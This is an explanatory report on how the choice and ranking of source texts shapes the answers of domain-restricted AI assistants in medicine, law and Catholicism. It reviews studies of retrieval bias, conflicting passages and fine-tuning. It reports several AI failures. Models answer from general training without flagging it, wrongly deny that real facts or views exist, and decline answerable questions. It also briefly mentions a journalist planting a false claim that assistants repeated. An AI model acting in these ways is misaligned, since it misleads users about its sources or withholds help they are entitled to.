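# How the choice of source texts shapes the answers of AI assistants in law, religion and medicine

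## What a bounded corpus is and why filling it involves value judgments

A domain-restricted assistant is an AI assistant that answers questions in one field from a limited set of texts that somebody chose for it, called its bounded corpus. A general chatbot, by contrast, draws on a large part of the public internet. Magisterium AI, for example, answers questions about Catholicism using only 27,000 documents connected to the Church, according to Brasch's Washington Post article *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal features* describes an assistant that researches and drafts for lawyers from a firm's own files and two of the company's databases, Westlaw and Practical Law. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from medical literature. Over 40% of US physicians consult it daily, by the company's own count, which the systematic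 review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* cites.

Curation means deciding which texts enter the corpus, which stay out or are later removed, and how to label and rank those that are kept. Every curator applies an admission rule, a written or unwritten test that a text must pass to get in. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it involves deciding which authorities count in a field where authorities disagree, and the assistant's users rarely learn that anyone made that decision.

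### Three ways to tie a model to chosen texts

OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a corpus and a language model writes its answer from the search results. The builder first cuts every document into passages, short stretches of text that the system stores and retrieves as units. When a question comes in, a component called the retriever picks the passages that seem to fit it best. The model then receives the question and those passages, usually with an instruction to use nothing else. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) describe building such a system for the guidelines of NICE, which writes national clinical guidance in the UK. They cut 300 guidelines into 10,195 passages, gave the model the ten best matches for each question, and told it to reply with a fixed sentence if none was relevant.

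A builder can instead train an existing model further on the chosen texts, which changes the model's parameters. The model then answers without looking anything up, so it has no page to cite, and what it writes may come from the chosen texts or from its earlier, general training.

The third method is a list of permitted websites. The model searches the live web, but the search tool returns results only from domains on the list. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, gives a limit of 100 domains. For a question about a diabetes drug, the guide's example permits PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and the US agencies CDC and FDA, and it blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

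Lewis and colleagues tried all three on the same seventy questions. A second language model scored each answer for faithfulness, roughly the share of its claims that the guideline text supports. The cleanest comparison is within one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.589 from memory, 0.883 with a web search limited to NICE's own site, and 0.991 with retrieval. Meditron3-8B, whose makers had trained it further on medical papers and guidelines, scored only 0.430. This is weak evidence against further training, since Meditron3-8B is a small model and its training texts ranged far beyond NICE.

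A list of permitted sources works as a boundary only if software enforces it. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, evaluated an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. When they merely named trusted domains in the model's instructions, the share of citations to those domains rose from 12% to 21%.

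Even an enforced list leaves part of the curation to the websites' owners. In November 2025, the CDC rewrote its vaccine-safety page to describe the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The new text contradicts the long-standing scientific conclusion, and experts quoted in Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* condemned it. The rewrite also changed the corpus of any developer who had copied OpenAI's example, without any change to the developer's settings.

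### Why builders do it

The main reason to use a bounded corpus is to reduce invented claims, and there is good evidence that it does. In the NICE study, retrieval raised the faithfulness of OpenAI's o4-mini from 0.348 to 0.995. Father Baggot, a priest quoted in National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI* in 2023, made the same case to Catholic users, calling a restricted database of Church documents "much less prone" to produce falsehoods from unreliable sources.

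Builders also want answers that people can check. Matthew Sanders, who runs the company behind Magisterium AI, told a forum covered by Catholic Review that ChatGPT's early answers did not show where they came from, and that his team set out to fix this by linking each answer to its source documents.

Citations also make people trust an answer more, and only partly because the citations are relevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate replies with no citations, one or five. People trusted the cited answers more even when the experimenters had attached random links, though not as much as when the links were relevant. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked a citation on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, just under 10%.

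A bounded corpus covers fewer questions. The Icelandic service's own library holds about 670 relevant articles, all from 2011 to 2013. Experts judged that answers from that library addressed the question 48.5% of the time, against 91.5% for open web search. Where the library did cover a question, its answers were better. Reviewers judged 87% of them publishable with minor edits, against 72% for the web. Restricting the corpus can therefore give a builder better answers, but it matters who draws the boundary and where.

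### What curators decide

Curating a corpus means deciding which texts to admit, exclude or later remove, which editions and translations to use, what date cut-off to set, and how to label and rank the texts. Most of these decisions look technical at the time.

Deciding which documents to admit involves a value judgment. Lewis and colleagues obtained 2,164 documents from NICE and kept 300, choosing the two most comprehensive types of guideline. That choice is sensible for a prototype, but it leaves out the technology appraisals, in which NICE judges whether new medicines work well enough for their cost. A drug often needs such an appraisal before the National Health Service adopts it, so a doctor who asks the system about a new drug's status is searching a corpus that lacks the deciding document. Designers can also ban a source outright, as in OpenAI's example, which blocks Wikipedia.

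A scripture, a legal code or a textbook may exist in several editions and many translations, but the retriever searches only the wording that the curator loaded. If that version's translator wrote "should" where another wrote "must", every user gets the milder rule. The cut-off date matters too. The NICE library is a snapshot from 16 July 2025, and the Icelandic one stops thirteen years before the referendum that brought it back into use.

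Labels identify what kind of text a passage is, for the reader and sometimes for the model. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains three that the company shows beside its references: "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" and "New Research". Each is informative, but a paper can carry all three and still represent one side of a dispute among specialists, which none of the labels would reveal. "Highly Relevant" also reflects ranking by the company's proprietary retrieval algorithm. Ranking has large effects because a model usually receives only a handful of passages. If a system passes on ten, a text that always ranks eleventh is effectively excluded from the corpus.

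Removing texts from a corpus gets the least attention. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for an assistant at the CERN physics laboratory, has an unusually explicit policy. Experts give each document a type, subject tags and a period of validity. When a new procedure replaces an old one, they either retire the old text or mark it as obsolete, and they keep a record of every change. A retired text cannot appear in any answer, but the assistant can still use a marked one to explain what people used to do and why they stopped. The choice matters little for a detector manual, but it might matter a great deal for a court ruling or a religious teaching.

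### Two competent curators

Suppose a small church publishes a handbook of rules, and the 1990 edition permits cremation. The synod, the church's governing assembly, voted for the change, but a third of the delegates opposed it and wrote a minority report. The synod printed the report with its proceedings. Some congregations still decline to hold funerals with cremation, and the synod lets them.

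Two curators each build a library for the church's assistant. One includes only texts in force, which means the current handbook and the synod's decrees. The other includes everything the synod has ever printed and labels each text with its date and status. When a member asks whether the church allows cremation, the assistant using the first library answers yes. The assistant using the second answers that the church has allowed it since 1990, over substantial opposition, and that some congregations still decline.

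Both curators' documents are genuine, correctly dated and correctly quoted. The curators disagree about what the library is for, and checking the documents further would not settle that. The fuller library is not clearly better. The short answer may serve a family with a funeral on Thursday well, and the long one could give a defeated argument more weight than the church does.

The church in the example is a contested tradition, a body of teaching or practice whose recognised members disagree about what it requires. The view in the minority report is a minority opinion, a position that a tradition records or tolerates but does not follow as its main rule.

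Librarians have long argued about the value judgments involved in choosing books. In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), Asheim held that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book and a censor for reasons to reject it. Selectors aim "to multiply the points of view which will find expression", according to a passage quoted in Pinnell-Stevens's *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*. In an extract from the Nebraska Library Commission, the difficult case for Asheim was a librarian who rejects, on personal judgment alone, a book with every legal right to be on the shelf. The distinction between selection and censorship helps less with a bounded corpus, because the product is meant to narrow the range of sources. A library reader can also see two opposed books side by side, whereas an assistant's user gets one composed answer.

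### How the decision disappears from view

The value judgment in curation is concealed in three senses, and none of them requires anyone to intend it.

Builders present the choice of sources as quality control. Thomson Reuters advertises more than 1,500 attorney-editors who "curate, validate, and organize" Westlaw's legal materials. Validating a ruling means checking that the text is genuine and the citation right, which has a correct answer, but curating can mean choosing between authorities, which may not have one. The founder of OpenEvidence, announcing an agreement with the New England Journal of Medicine, spoke of "trusted, expert sources" without saying whose trust counted.

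Researchers can build the same assumption into a test. In the Icelandic study, reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an article from the service's own library only as outdated, because editors had already vetted it. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Because of it, the flags could not have exposed a slanted article in the library.

The closest study of quality as a standard for selecting text concerns general training data. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used to pick web text for GPT-3. The filter favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers, and it gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.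 Its scores did not correspond to factuality ratings for news sources or to literary prizes. A curator who reads each text can do better than that filter, but someone still has to choose what counts as "high quality".

The decision also comes before any user asks a question. The NICE researchers fixed their 300 documents in July 2025, and a doctor who types a question months later will not see the other 1,864 mentioned. The doctor could ask for a missing document only if they already knew it existed. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users choose beforehand which kinds of source a query may draw on, but note that few mainstream systems offer this.

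Finally, citations show only what the assistant used. OpenAI's inline citations cover only the most relevant pages. A developer can request the longer list of everything the model consulted, but that list cannot include pages the filter kept out. OpenEvidence's labels likewise explain only the sources it cited. Librarians, whose job includes judging collections, cannot get access to the product as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. A total gap tends to be visible, as when 70% of the answers from the Icelandic library carried a notice that its material was insufficient. A partial gap is harder to notice, because if the library holds only one side of a dispute, the retriever still finds relevant passages and the answer looks complete.

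The two answers in the church example differ even though nobody has invented a source or planted false text. Those are separate, better-known problems. Citations to works that do not exist have become rare in at least one major product. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, though they did not test whether the references supported the claims. They did find that the concentration of citations in particular journals varied by specialty, which is a matter of selection. Outsiders can also plant false text for an assistant to find. Einarsson and colleagues recount how a journalist put a made-up claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream assistants repeat it within a day.

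### Two kinds of faithfulness

An answer is corpus-faithful if the texts in the corpus support every claim in it. The faithfulness score in the NICE study is similar, but it compares an answer only with the retrieved passages, not the whole corpus. Lewis and colleagues point out that this score does not detect omissions, and that a system that repeats an error in a guideline still scores well. When seven clinicians reviewed the answers, most of those they marked unsafe were incomplete but contained nothing invented.

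An answer is tradition-faithful if it gives each position the standing it has within the tradition. That means presenting the main rule as the main rule, a tolerated minority opinion as tolerated, and an open question as open. Judging whether an answer does this takes knowledge of the tradition from outside the corpus.

Source-dependence is the degree to which the answer to a question changes with the source behind it. In the invented church, it would be high for cremation and close to zero for the year of the church's founding. One way to measure it is with an ablation test, which involves removing a text or group of texts from the corpus, asking the same questions again, and measuring how the answers change. Taking the minority report out of the second curator's library would be a small ablation test.

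## How the make-up of a corpus becomes an answer

A text can be in a corpus and never affect an answer. In the church example, the second curator's library contains the minority report on cremation. A member who asks about cremation will hear of the report only if a passage from it gets through several rounds of selection and the model then mentions it.

### From document to answer

Software first splits each document into passages, often by a crude method. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) cut 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters, breaking at line ends. This can separate an argument from the words that identify it. Suppose the third page of the minority report begins "We cannot accept this change, for the reasons given above." That passage names neither cremation nor the report, so a search for cremation may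 miss it. A search may also find a passage that states the dissenters' view but, cut off from its heading, reads like the church's own teaching.

The system then builds an index of the passages. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. The standard formula for searching it, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. If the question is about "cremation", BM25 would miss a report that only uses the phrase "burning the dead". For a dense index, a neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then does the same to the question and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. This search would probably find the report, but the network learned what counts as similar from texts that the curator never saw.

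When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages and keeps the best k, often five or ten. Thakur and colleagues' retriever combined both kinds of index. On questions that the library could answer, it ranked the passage the question was based on in its top five 91% of the time. Each of those questions depended on a single fact, but a question on which a tradition disagrees needs a passage from each side. If each passage had an independent 91% chance of being retrieved, the retriever would find both 83% of the time. That is an overestimate, because the two passages compete for the same five places.

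Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question alongside each candidate passage and reorders the list. It usually scores each passage's relevance separately, so five clear statements of the majority rule can fill the top five places even though the last four add almost nothing to the first.

Finally, the model can leave out a view when it writes the answer, perhaps because it was told to keep the answer short or because nine passages support the opposite view.

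### The odds for a minority view

Suppose the library holds 200 passages relevant to cremation and ten of them come from the minority report. The minority view's share of the relevant passages, p, is then 5%. If the retriever drew passages at random, each draw would miss the report with probability 1 − p, and k draws would all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one passage from the report appears is therefore

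1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5% of the passages in a corpus are of a given kind, the chance that five passages drawn at random include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With ten passages the chance is about 40%, and reaching 95% would take 59. The formula treats the draws as independent, but drawing ten without replacement from 200 passages raises the chance only from 40% to 41%.

| Minority share of relevant passages (p) | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
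|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% |

The share p counts passages, not people or arguments. A third of the synod's delegates opposed cremation, and if a third of the passages were theirs, their view would appear 87% of the time even at k = 5. Their share is 5% because they wrote one report, while the majority's decision is repeated in the decree, the handbook and every leaflet based on them. Longer texts also count for more because they yield more passages. Among the newer pages of the Minecraft wiki, the median page yielded two passages and the longest yielded 64.

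A curator can lower p without removing anything. Adding another 200 passages of commentary on the majority's decision would reduce p to 2.5%, and the report's chance of appearing among ten passages would drop from 40% to 22%.

Even when the report appears, it can be heavily outnumbered. At p = 5% and k = 10, it supplies one passage against the majority's nine in nearly four out of five of the cases where it appears.

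### What rankings favour

Real retrievers rank passages instead of drawing them at random, and the same wording generally brings back the same passages. So when the formula gives the minority report a 40% chance of being retrieved, in practice either everyone who types a given question gets it or nobody does. The formula is still useful as a baseline for judging whether ranking helps or hurts a view. Ranking could help, since a report that discusses only cremation may rank above a handbook page that mentions it among twenty other rules. But there is now good evidence that retrievers also rank passages by features unrelated to the question, and some of these features probably put dissenting views at a disadvantage.

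*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) traces one such preference to how people build training data. Annotators mark a few documents as relevant to each question and never look at most of the rest. A retriever trained on their labels can learn what a typical labelled document looks like, as well as what makes a document relevant to a question.

To test whether a leading dense retriever's embeddings reflect a general preference for some documents, researchers trained a simple classifier on them to separate documents marked relevant from unjudged ones, without showing it any question. If there were no such preference, the classifier should have done no better than chance on new documents. On a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, it scored a relevant document above an unjudged one about 93% of the time. The preference did not appear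 in two collections of scientific and medical texts, where the classifier did no better than chance.

Documents that the classifier scored low were also harder for dense retrievers to find. Valentini and colleagues measured how high each document ranked for the questions it answers. On most collections, all three dense retrievers they tested ranked the low-scoring documents lower, while BM25 showed no consistent pattern. Low-scoring documents might differ in other ways, so the researchers also matched 1,000 high-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs with low-scoring ones that were similar on ten measures, including length, vocabulary and density of names. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The dense retrievers still found the high-scoring paragraphs much more easily, but the gap for BM25 was considerably smaller.

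This evidence is correlational, as Valentini and colleagues acknowledge, but their smaller experiment shows the mechanism can work. They attached a meaningless marker to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and to 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on that set had trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker.

The retriever's embeddings favour Wikipedia paragraphs that are comprehensive and explanatory over those that are brief and fragmentary. Among answers from question-and-answer forums, they favour conceptual explanation over step-by-step instructions. Longer documents also tend to score higher, with correlations between length and score of up to 0.45, though there was almost no correlation for web pages.

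An overview of a church's teaching fits the favoured style well. A minority report is more likely to fit the other style, since it answers a particular motion and assumes that the reader has seen it. This is an inference, because Valentini and colleagues tested neither dissents nor rulings, and they measured rankings, not the answers a model would write from them.

Dense retrievers also tend to favor passages whose answers are likelier according to the language models they are built on, which learned many facts in general training. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician, one passage named India and the other Bulgaria. In every pair, one answer was likelier according to the underlying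 model. A retriever that matched only the subject and the type of fact would have favored the likelier answer in about half the pairs. The eight retrievers favored it in 62.5% to 94.6% of pairs, and the largest had the highest rate.

In a harder test, the passage with the expected answer did not address the question. It said, for example, that Roy had died in India. Depending on the retriever, such passages still won 37% to 65% of the time.

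That bias can help when a question has one right answer and the model has learned it. But Avigad and colleagues also used questions with several correct answers, and every retriever still favoured the one its model had already learned. The curator of a bounded corpus sets the boundary to keep general training out of the answers. Yet that training still helps determine which of the curator's passages the model receives, which gives the best-known position in a dispute an advantage.

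### Choosing passages by viewpoint

Even if retrievers had no such preferences, ranking by relevance would still be a problem, because the passages that best match a question tend to resemble each other and the top ten may all make the same point. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on four collections, two based on social surveys and two on debates, in which each passage is labelled with the viewpoint it supports. For each question, a selection method chose up to 1,024 tokens of text (several hundred words) from passages already known to be on topic. Its score was the share of labelled viewpoints supported by at least one selected passage.

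| Selection method | Average of four collections | European Social Survey only |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.816 | 0.624 |
| Dense relevance ranking | 0.857 | 0.731 |
| Random choice | 0.914 | 0.842 |
| Relevance with a penalty for similarity | 0.922 | 0.843 |
| Duan and colleagues' method | 0.959 | 0.889 |
| Best possible selection | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Choosing passages at random covered more viewpoints than choosing the most relevant ones, and a reranker covered fewer still. The best possible selection fitted nearly every viewpoint into the same space, so lack of space was not the obstacle.

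The averages should be interpreted cautiously because two of the four collections have only six questions each. On the largest, with 97 questions, random choice, relevance ranking and reranking all scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Its pools averaged nine passages, so there were few ways to choose badly. The damage was greatest in the survey collections.

The penalty for similarity, a remedy dating from 1998, marks a passage down if it resembles one already chosen. Its weakness is that similarity in wording doesn't always match similarity in views. "The synod permits cremation" and "The synod should not permit cremation" share most of their words, while two defences of the same rule may share hardly any.

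Duan and colleagues' method adds one passage at a time. At each step, it predicts how many new viewpoints each remaining passage would add. It learns from labelled examples but needs no labels when it runs. It does modestly better than the similarity penalty, though with so few questions, most of the difference is within the margin of error. Duan and colleagues also did not check whether selecting passages that cover more viewpoints led to answers that cover more of them.

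A selection method can only choose from the documents in the corpus. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports success in correcting both political and gender bias in a system's answers. Correcting gender bias reduced relevance more than correcting political bias did, because the pool had fewer documents representing the neglected group.

The choice of documents still matters when the selection is much larger. *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis* (Rangreji, Zhong and Field, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing 1,000 documents from a collection of about 171,000. It posed 26 open-ended questions to two such collections, one of COVID-19 research papers and one of patients' reviews of doctors. Four programs then extracted themes from each selection. With one program on the COVID-19 papers, the three strongest selection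 methods yielded only 52% to 64% of each other's relevant themes. Some of that mismatch may come from the program, which drew up its themes from a random 500 of the 1,000 documents.

Here, random selection covered under 10% of the relevant themes that other methods found, because most papers in the collection had nothing to do with the question. Duan and colleagues' pools, by contrast, were on topic from the start. Random selection protects minority views only if the irrelevant material has been removed first.

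One of the questions concerned the pandemic's effect on violence in society. Keyword search matched the word "society" to the names of surgical and cardiological societies, and about 300 of its 1,000 documents ended up under medical specialties. A dense search of the same collection produced a separate theme on violence against health workers. A combination of the two methods merged domestic violence, mental health and women's issues into one theme of 270 documents. Someone who read only one of these analyses would have had little reason to suspect that the others differed.

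### When the passages disagree

A model may receive passages from both sides of the cremation dispute. Most experiments on conflicting passages ask for a yes or a no, which makes effects easy to measure but rules out the best answer to many contested questions, that the sources disagree. The results are therefore better evidence of what influences a model's choice than of what an assistant would write. Most of the models tested are also small or at least a generation old.

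The number of passages on each side affects a model's answer, and so does repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with an average of nine web passages for each. Four models agreed with the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. In another test, every passage opposed the answer the model had given unaided. The model changed its answer in 63% to 68% of cases when the passages were different documents, and in 70% to 77% when they were reworded copies of a single document.

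Different documents were more persuasive than repeated copies when there were only one or two passages, but repetition became more persuasive as copies accumulated. When the model began with one passage from each side, repetition had much less effect, though in some of the smaller models it was still more persuasive than variety.

A majority text can benefit twice from the way institutions publish. Every leaflet that restates a decree raises the decree's share of the passages, and the restatements then influence the model's answer as if they were separate evidence. Removing duplicates helps with both problems, but deciding whether two commentaries on a decree are duplicates takes judgment.

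Labels can also affect how much weight a model gives a source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 models preferred information attributed to governments or newspapers over similar information attributed to individuals or social media, though repeating the less credible source reversed this preference. A curator who labels a handbook "official" may therefore be giving it extra weight, which could be right if the tradition also gives it that weight.

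The evidence on whether the order of source documents affects answers is mixed. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web document supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. Accuracy without any documents was 82.4%, so adding the pair made almost no difference when the correct document came first and lowered accuracy when it came second.

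*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) also used health questions and found that order had very little effect. The mix of helpful and misleading passages in the pool mattered more. Han and colleagues took a bare yes or no from the model's probabilities, which may make the effect of order look larger than it would be in a written answer. Where order does matter, the reranker affects the answer both by selecting the passages and by determining which side comes first.

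A model's answer also depends on what it learned before it was given any passages. In Naphade's tests, showing a model all the passages for a question changed its answer only 10% to 22% of the time. Larger models' answers tended to change less, though the trend was weak and came from only ten models and 100 questions.

Builders can make a model rely more on the passages it is given, but its answers will then tend to reproduce the library's errors and omissions as well. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly on its own and supplies a passage with a wrong answer. An ordinary set-up gave a wrong answer for 20% of these misleading passages, while AdaCAD, a method that favours the supplied text, did so for 70%.

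Asking a model which source shaped its answer is not a very reliable way to find out. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which passage would most change its answer if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model identified the right passage on 26% of questions. Learning which texts an answer depends on requires an ablation test like this one, or something similar.

Models can usually detect disagreement when asked to look for it. Naphade's models detected conflicts about 90% of the time and assigned passages to the correct side about 76% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement missing from answers is lost because of how assistants are designed. An assistant told to find and report opposing positions might do far better than these yes/no results imply, and developers of medical systems are already working on ways to flag conflicting evidence.

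### When the corpus is silent

Sometimes no passage answers the question. Builders usually want the model to say so, but models often answer from their general training instead, and the reader may not be able to tell which sentences came from the library.

Thakur and colleagues designed their Minecraft library to study this. They froze it at 31 March 2025 and wrote 700 questions that it could answer and 300 about things added to the game's documentation later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The library covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model correctly answered that the passages did not contain the information. Another incorrectly answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give no protection. A third, working without retrieval, made up a figure of eight points. The real figure is four.

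On average, the 27 models admitted that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of such questions without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Even with retrieval, they denied something real or gave an unsupported answer in more than four cases out of ten. Letting the model search again when it judged its passages insufficient lowered the rate of such admissions to 46.4% and barely improved its accuracy on the answerable questions. Adding a reranker and automatic rewriting of the question also lowered the admission rate in all 12 models tested. This may be because extra passages on related subjects make the evidence look sufficient, though Thakur and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

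For a contested tradition, wrongly denying that a view existed is arguably worse than inventing one. If a library lacks a synod's minority report, an assistant might tell a church member that nobody in the synod opposed cremation. The member would probably assume that the church's records showed this, when the assistant had only found no opposition in the texts it had.

A builder can instruct a model to answer only from the passages, but when Thakur and colleagues tried this, models declined many questions that they could have answered. One small model, which its makers had trained specifically to abstain, did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

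*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, reports a similar failure. When the retriever missed the right document, two of the three models tested treated the five abstracts they had received as the whole record and declined to answer, though they sometimes got the same questions right without any documents. This is a defect in a general assistant, but declining is the honest response for one meant to answer only from its library, provided the refusal makes clear only that the search found nothing. The library, or the tradition, may still contain an answer.

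### Training on the texts instead

Further training lets a corpus shape a model's answers without retrieving passages. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict the text of the documents themselves, from supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on labelled examples, typically questions paired with answers.

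A small corpus usually offers too little text for the first method. *SPA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to use software to expand the corpus into a much larger set of synthetic texts, then train on those. This expansion adds another stage of curation. If it produced ten restatements of the handbook for every one of the minority report, it would shrink the minority's share just as reprints do, and a list of the original documents would not reveal it.

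*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that medical training clearly beat retrieval from textbook material when a small model answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. Retrieval brought no significant gain. In the NICE study, retrieval did much better than training, but the tasks were different. Exam questions draw on broad knowledge and have a fixed set of options, while the NICE study measured how faithfully answers followed particular guidelines.

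Training has drawbacks besides the missing citations. Knowledge stored in a model's parameters is hard to update, according to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), and a trained model is bad at recognising what it never learned. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), researchers gave models a record of a user's past conversations, either through retrieval or through training, and asked about subjects that had never come up. The retrieval system correctly identified these subjects as absent 99% of the time, and the trained model 8.7%. Part of the gap arose because only the retrieval system had been told to say no when nothing relevant turned up. With the same instruction, the trained model reached 53.3%. A retrieval system can detect when its best match is poor, but a trained model has no equivalent signal.

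Combining training on a field's texts with document retrieval does not automatically bring the benefits of both. *ChipLingo* (2026) reports that a chip-design model, after training on texts from the field, relied more on what it had absorbed and tended to ignore the documents it retrieved. In response, its developers trained it on examples with relevant, irrelevant and incomplete search results. An assistant with this problem could show users current documents but base its answers on the older texts it was trained on.

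Further training also makes ablation tests harder, because a curator has to retrain the model for each one. With retrieval, the curator can run a test as soon as the index is up to date.

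## Catholic assistants: official teaching, theologians' opinions and open questions

Catholicism gives people choosing an assistant's source texts more help than most traditions do, because the Church has a recognised scale for how much authority a text carries and the pope can end a dispute by ruling on it. This makes it a favourable case for testing whether official grading can settle which texts an assistant should rely on.

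Magisterium AI is the best-documented attempt. Longbeard, a private company founded by Matthew Sanders, launched it in July 2023 and named it after the Latin term for both the Church's authority to teach and the teaching itself. Longbeard reports that by the end of April 2025, 510,173 people had used it and sent just over two million prompts. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the product handles its sources, but much of its evidence also comes from the company. Longbeard gave Ang, who works at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, confidential material, including an investor presentation and more than 350 user comments. Sanders also commented on an earlier version of the article. Ang declares no conflict of interest and reports several failures, but outsiders cannot check the figures on user feedback.

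### How the Church grades its teaching

The grades depend on who is teaching, what the subject is, and whether they mean to settle the matter for good. Ang sets them out at length, and a simplified version follows.

| Grade | How it arises | What it asks of Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Solemn definition | A pope, or a council of the world's bishops with the pope, formally defines a doctrine | Acceptance as final |
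| Universal ordinary teaching | Bishops across the world agree with the pope that Catholics must hold a doctrine definitively | Acceptance as final |
| Non-definitive teaching | A pope or bishop teaches without defining anything, as in most encyclicals (papal letters on doctrine) | "Religious submission" of mind and will, which is less than an act of faith |
| Theologians' opinions | Scholars write books and articles | Nothing beyond the strength of the argument |

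The Church considers the first two grades infallible. The third covers most of what popes and bishops write. According to *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's 1964 document on the Church, the weight of a teaching in this grade varies with the kind of document, how often the doctrine recurs and how the author expresses it.

This scale is hard to apply in retrieval because one document can contain statements of different grades. A council may surround a single infallible definition with arguments and scriptural references that are not infallible. Software that labels the whole document and then cuts it into passages will give the definition and the arguments the same label.

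Language models tend to treat restatements of one text as separate evidence, which is usually a fault. In Catholic teaching, repetition does add authority, but only when popes or bishops do the repeating. Twenty commentaries that restate a papal letter add twenty documents to the library without making the letter more authoritative.

### Three hard questions

In January 2025 Ang asked Magisterium AI three difficult questions and compared its replies with those of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app. Ang first asked how to reconcile Pope Francis's remark in Singapore in 2024 that "all religions are paths to reach God" with two earlier documents. These teach that the one true religion subsists in the Catholic Church and that God offers salvation through Christ. Magisterium AI replied that the remark could be read as respect for people's sincere search for God, while the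 fullness of truth remained in the Church.

The second question was about a conflict between Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and the current Catechism, the Church's official summary of its beliefs. Aquinas thought it praiseworthy to kill a criminal who endangered the community, but the Catechism calls the death penalty "inadmissible". Magisterium AI explained the difference as a development of doctrine, adding that modern states have other ways to protect the public.

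The third was a puzzle in Church law about who can ordain. Canon 1012 makes a bishop the minister of ordination, but in 1400, 1427 and 1489 popes allowed certain abbots, who were only priests, to ordain their own monks. Magisterium AI stated the rule, acknowledged the exceptions and attributed them to the needs of monasteries. ChatGPT replied that an ordination by such an abbot would be invalid, although the Church has never declared those ordinations invalid.

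Ang preferred Magisterium AI's answers to ChatGPT's in the first and third tests and found them comparable, though better organised, in the second. Gemini declined the first two questions and did well on the third. This is weak evidence, since Ang was the only judge, used no scoring scheme and tested systems that are now nearly two years old. The prompts also made the task easier. Each quoted or summarised the key points of the conflicting texts, so the retriever did not have to find the second side of the dispute, and two were requests for a way to reconcile the texts, which assumes that they can be reconciled.

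The tests suggest that Magisterium AI is less strictly confined to its corpus than Brasch described. Its third answer cited only the Code of Canon Law and gave no source for its explanation of the needs of monasteries. Ang found the explanation plausible, and it may well have come from the underlying model's general training. Ang also asked whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones* and got detailed reviews, while a question about the 2024 film *Conclave* produced generic remarks drawn largely from a web search.

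### Which texts belong in the library

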